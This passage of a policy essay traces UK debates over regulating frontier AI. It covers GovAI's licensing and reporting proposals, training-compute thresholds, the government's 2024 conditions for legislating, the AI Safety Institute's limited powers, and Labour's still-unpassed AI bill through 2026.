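They were less definite about enforcement. They regarded self-regulation as an important first step, but thought governments would have to help create the standards and make sure companies complied. One option was to let a supervisory authority penalise companies that broke the rules. Another was to require companies to get a licence in advance. Licensing fits the argument about spread better, because a fine doesn't undo the spread of a model. But it demands more of the regulator, which would have to judge whether a new model was safe enough. In 2024 the government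 thought existing techniques might not be able to show that any model was safe.

Many specialists supported the standards themselves. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), by Jonas Schuett and colleagues, surveyed experts from labs, universities and civil society on 50 statements about what leading labs should do. About 98% agreed that labs should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities and allow outside audits. According to GovAI, the results circulated widely among policymakers in the UK and the EU. The results support regulation less strongly than they appear to, since people can agree that labs should do something without wanting the law to require it.

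In its submission to DSIT, CLTR asked for rules that covered more people. It wanted technical standards and best-practice guidelines to be compulsory for everyone who develops, deploys or uses a foundation model, which would have included Count Your Pennies as well as the model's developer. Anderljung and his co-authors were concerned with severe risks to public safety, so their rules might not have applied to a model whose only known fault was discriminating against job applicants.

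### Counting operations

A law on frontier models needs a way to decide which models it covers, preferably before training begins. The obvious candidate is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

People at GovAI had suggested rules based on computing power before. *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, by Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, recommended that AI companies report training runs above a very high threshold, and perhaps in future apply for a licence for them. It also recommended that companies providing computing power check who their customers are, as banks do, which could help officials notice a large unreported training run. Two of the five signatories, Anderljung and Lennart Heim, worked at GovAI, which published the response with a note that it did not represent the organisation's views. GovAI gave the review separate evidence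 in its own name.

The EU's initial threshold, for example, was 10^25 operations. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters (the values in the model that training adjusts) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, takes about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold. With half as much data, it takes 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. A developer knows these numbers roughly before it starts training, and in 2023 very few developers could afford to reach the threshold. Seger (2024), in *UK AI Strategy Beyond 2024*, attributed this to the cost of computing power and talented staff, citing the $10 billion that OpenAI received from Microsoft in 2023.

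Developers keep learning to do more with the same number of operations, so models below the threshold become more capable. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability each year, a model that took 10^25 operations in 2023 takes only 1.25 × 10^24 in 2026, an eighth of the threshold. Smaller developers can also catch up by training on the outputs of more capable models, as Seger pointed out. As chips improve, more companies cross the threshold with models that are far from the frontier. Raising the threshold would exempt those companies, but also more of the small, efficient models that might be dangerous.

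Half of those who answered DSIT's question on compute thought it was an inadequate proxy for deciding what rules a model needs, and some preferred to assess capabilities and uses. The UK government largely agreed. It wanted to define the scope of any rules by capability wherever possible, but pointed out that some controls might have to apply before anyone knew what a model could do. It provisionally planned to set thresholds that would change over time and to combine training compute with capability tests in particular areas of risk.

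It did not settle how to combine the two limits. If a model had to exceed both, the law would not cover small but dangerous models. If exceeding either were enough, many more developers would have to test their models to find out whether the law applied. The second option seems better if the tests are cheap, but good tests for dangerous capabilities may not be.

### Market power and speculative risks

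At DSIT's roundtables with industry, participants warned that regulation could entrench the market leaders it was meant to restrain, while small businesses and open-source developers struggled with the cost of compliance. They disagreed on whether licensing foundation models would encourage responsible innovation or concentrate power in a few established companies. Someone might understandably be suspicious of a case for licensing written partly by employees of those companies.

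A high threshold deals with part of this objection, because a start-up that adapts another company's model would have no new duties. It helps less with a company trying to become a frontier developer, which would face the added expense of a licence. But the objection applies mostly to licensing. A reporting requirement would keep out hardly anyone, because filing a report costs very little compared with training a frontier model.

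Others thought the risks too speculative to regulate. Sunak promised not to "rush to regulate", and the government accepted that people disagreed about how likely AI systems were to escape human control. A good rule against a harm that nobody has seen is hard to write. But if capabilities appear unexpectedly and then spread too widely to be recalled, a government that waits for clear evidence of harm may get it too late to do much. This is a strong argument for testing and reporting, which are how anyone would find out whether the risks are real, but a weaker one for any particular restriction.

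### The government's conditions for legislating

By February 2024, the government had accepted much of this. In section 5.2 of its response, it predicted that every country would eventually want binding rules for developers of highly capable general-purpose AI. It said that companies were competing intensely to release more capable systems, that their commercial incentives might not match the public good, and that voluntary arrangements would become much harder to manage if more companies began competing.

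The duties the government was considering included openness about training data, risk management, company governance, and action against misuse or unfair bias. It was also exploring licences and permits, which some respondents had suggested. The duty to act against bias might have applied to the developer of the model behind Ms Smith's rejection, if that model was capable enough to be covered. But the developer was abroad, and the government said only that it would keep assessing whether the rules needed to apply outside the UK.

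Ministers set a demanding test for introducing any of this. They would want to be satisfied that:

- existing safeguards were no longer adequate;
- they had found measures that would reduce the risks in a targeted way;
- they could not rely on all the relevant companies to carry out voluntary measures effectively;
- existing legal powers could not deal with the risks;
- new rules would reduce the risks significantly without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

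Each condition is reasonable, but a government that would rather wait can nearly always find one that isn't met.

In the meantime, the government relied on voluntary commitments. Before the November 2023 summit, Donelan wrote to seven frontier AI companies asking them to publish their safety policies, and all seven did. The government also published a guide to nine safety processes. One was "responsible capability scaling", in which a company plans how it will manage the risks before its models become more capable. Others included testing models, protecting them from theft and monitoring misuse. These processes largely overlap with the standards in *Frontier AI Regulation*, but the law did not require companies to follow them.

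Leading companies also promised the AI Safety Institute, which had grown out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, priority access to their systems. The institute would test the most advanced models before and after release, research safety and share what it learned. It was not a regulator and would not certify any model as safe. If it found a dangerous capability, it would discuss safeguards with the developer and work with the rest of government, but it could not order the company to delay a release.

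Participants discussed the institute's lack of power at a roundtable that GovAI held with the think tank Demos in January 2024. According to Seger, some feared that the institute would become a research group with little influence on policy. Others replied that only a body without regulatory powers could work with its counterparts abroad. That reply isn't very convincing, because financial regulators routinely cooperate across borders. A better defence of the institute's lack of power is that companies may be more open with people who can't punish them.

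The government's plan was somewhat circular. Ministers would legislate once they had evidence that voluntary measures were failing, but much of that evidence would have to come from an institute that depended on AI companies' cooperation.

Section 5.2 cites no work by GovAI. Its footnotes mostly cite government documents, along with statements by AI companies and the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause.

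Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute credited the government with strengthening its light-touch approach in response to general-purpose AI. In *The UK is heading in the right direction on AI regulation*, written for CLTR, Whittlestone, Shaffer Shane and Robinson were pleased that the government now firmly recognised the need for binding requirements, but thought it was "moving too slowly".

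The government promised to consult experts in summer 2024 and to publish an update on developers' responsibilities by the end of that year, but it gave no date for a bill. A House of Commons committee had already asked for a tightly focused AI bill in August 2023, and the King's Speech that November made only a minor reference to AI, as Seger noted. Ministers had reason to be careful about detailed safety rules, which could become outdated quickly. But a bill that only required developers to report large training runs would have been much simpler to write, and it would have made the government less dependent on information that companies volunteered.

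### Labour's promised bill

The Conservatives lost the July 2024 election before their update was due. Labour had promised in its manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the King's Speech that month, the new government said it would seek to establish suitable legislation, but it did not include an AI bill in its programme. In November 2024, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that legislation the following year would turn the voluntary agreements into law and make the AI Safety Institute independent of ministers. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 without passing a new statute.

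Some advice to ministers went beyond regulating the frontier. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argued that a frontier safety bill could be justified only alongside more money for existing regulators and a plan for closing the other known gaps in the law. Rules for a handful of developers would not help a regulator that can't afford technical staff. But tying a short bill to many other measures could delay it.

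In July 2025, Ritchie and colleagues noted that Labour had still not acted on its promise. They proposed a flexible, principles-based regulator, which is the clearest recommendation on frontier AI in the UK from people writing at GovAI. Anderljung co-wrote both this proposal and the 2023 paper. A detailed rule might require developers to run a particular biology test before release. A principle would instead require them to show that the model doesn't give dangerous help to someone trying to make a pathogen, and let them choose the evidence. The principle would still make sense after the test became obsolete, which matters a great deal when models change every few months. But companies would be less sure what the law requires, and the regulator would need staff who could tell good evidence from bad.

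Parliament was still waiting for a dedicated AI bill in September 2026, when a parliamentary committee called for one. Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). On 30 November, in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office set out his warning that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. He called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and also said he would chair a new Cabinet committee on the subject.

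Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. In 2023, Anderljung and his co-authors wanted disclosure and independent checks from developers, among other things. The G20 includes the United States and China, so an agreement could easily take longer than a British bill would have. The UK would probably still need its own law to make companies comply.
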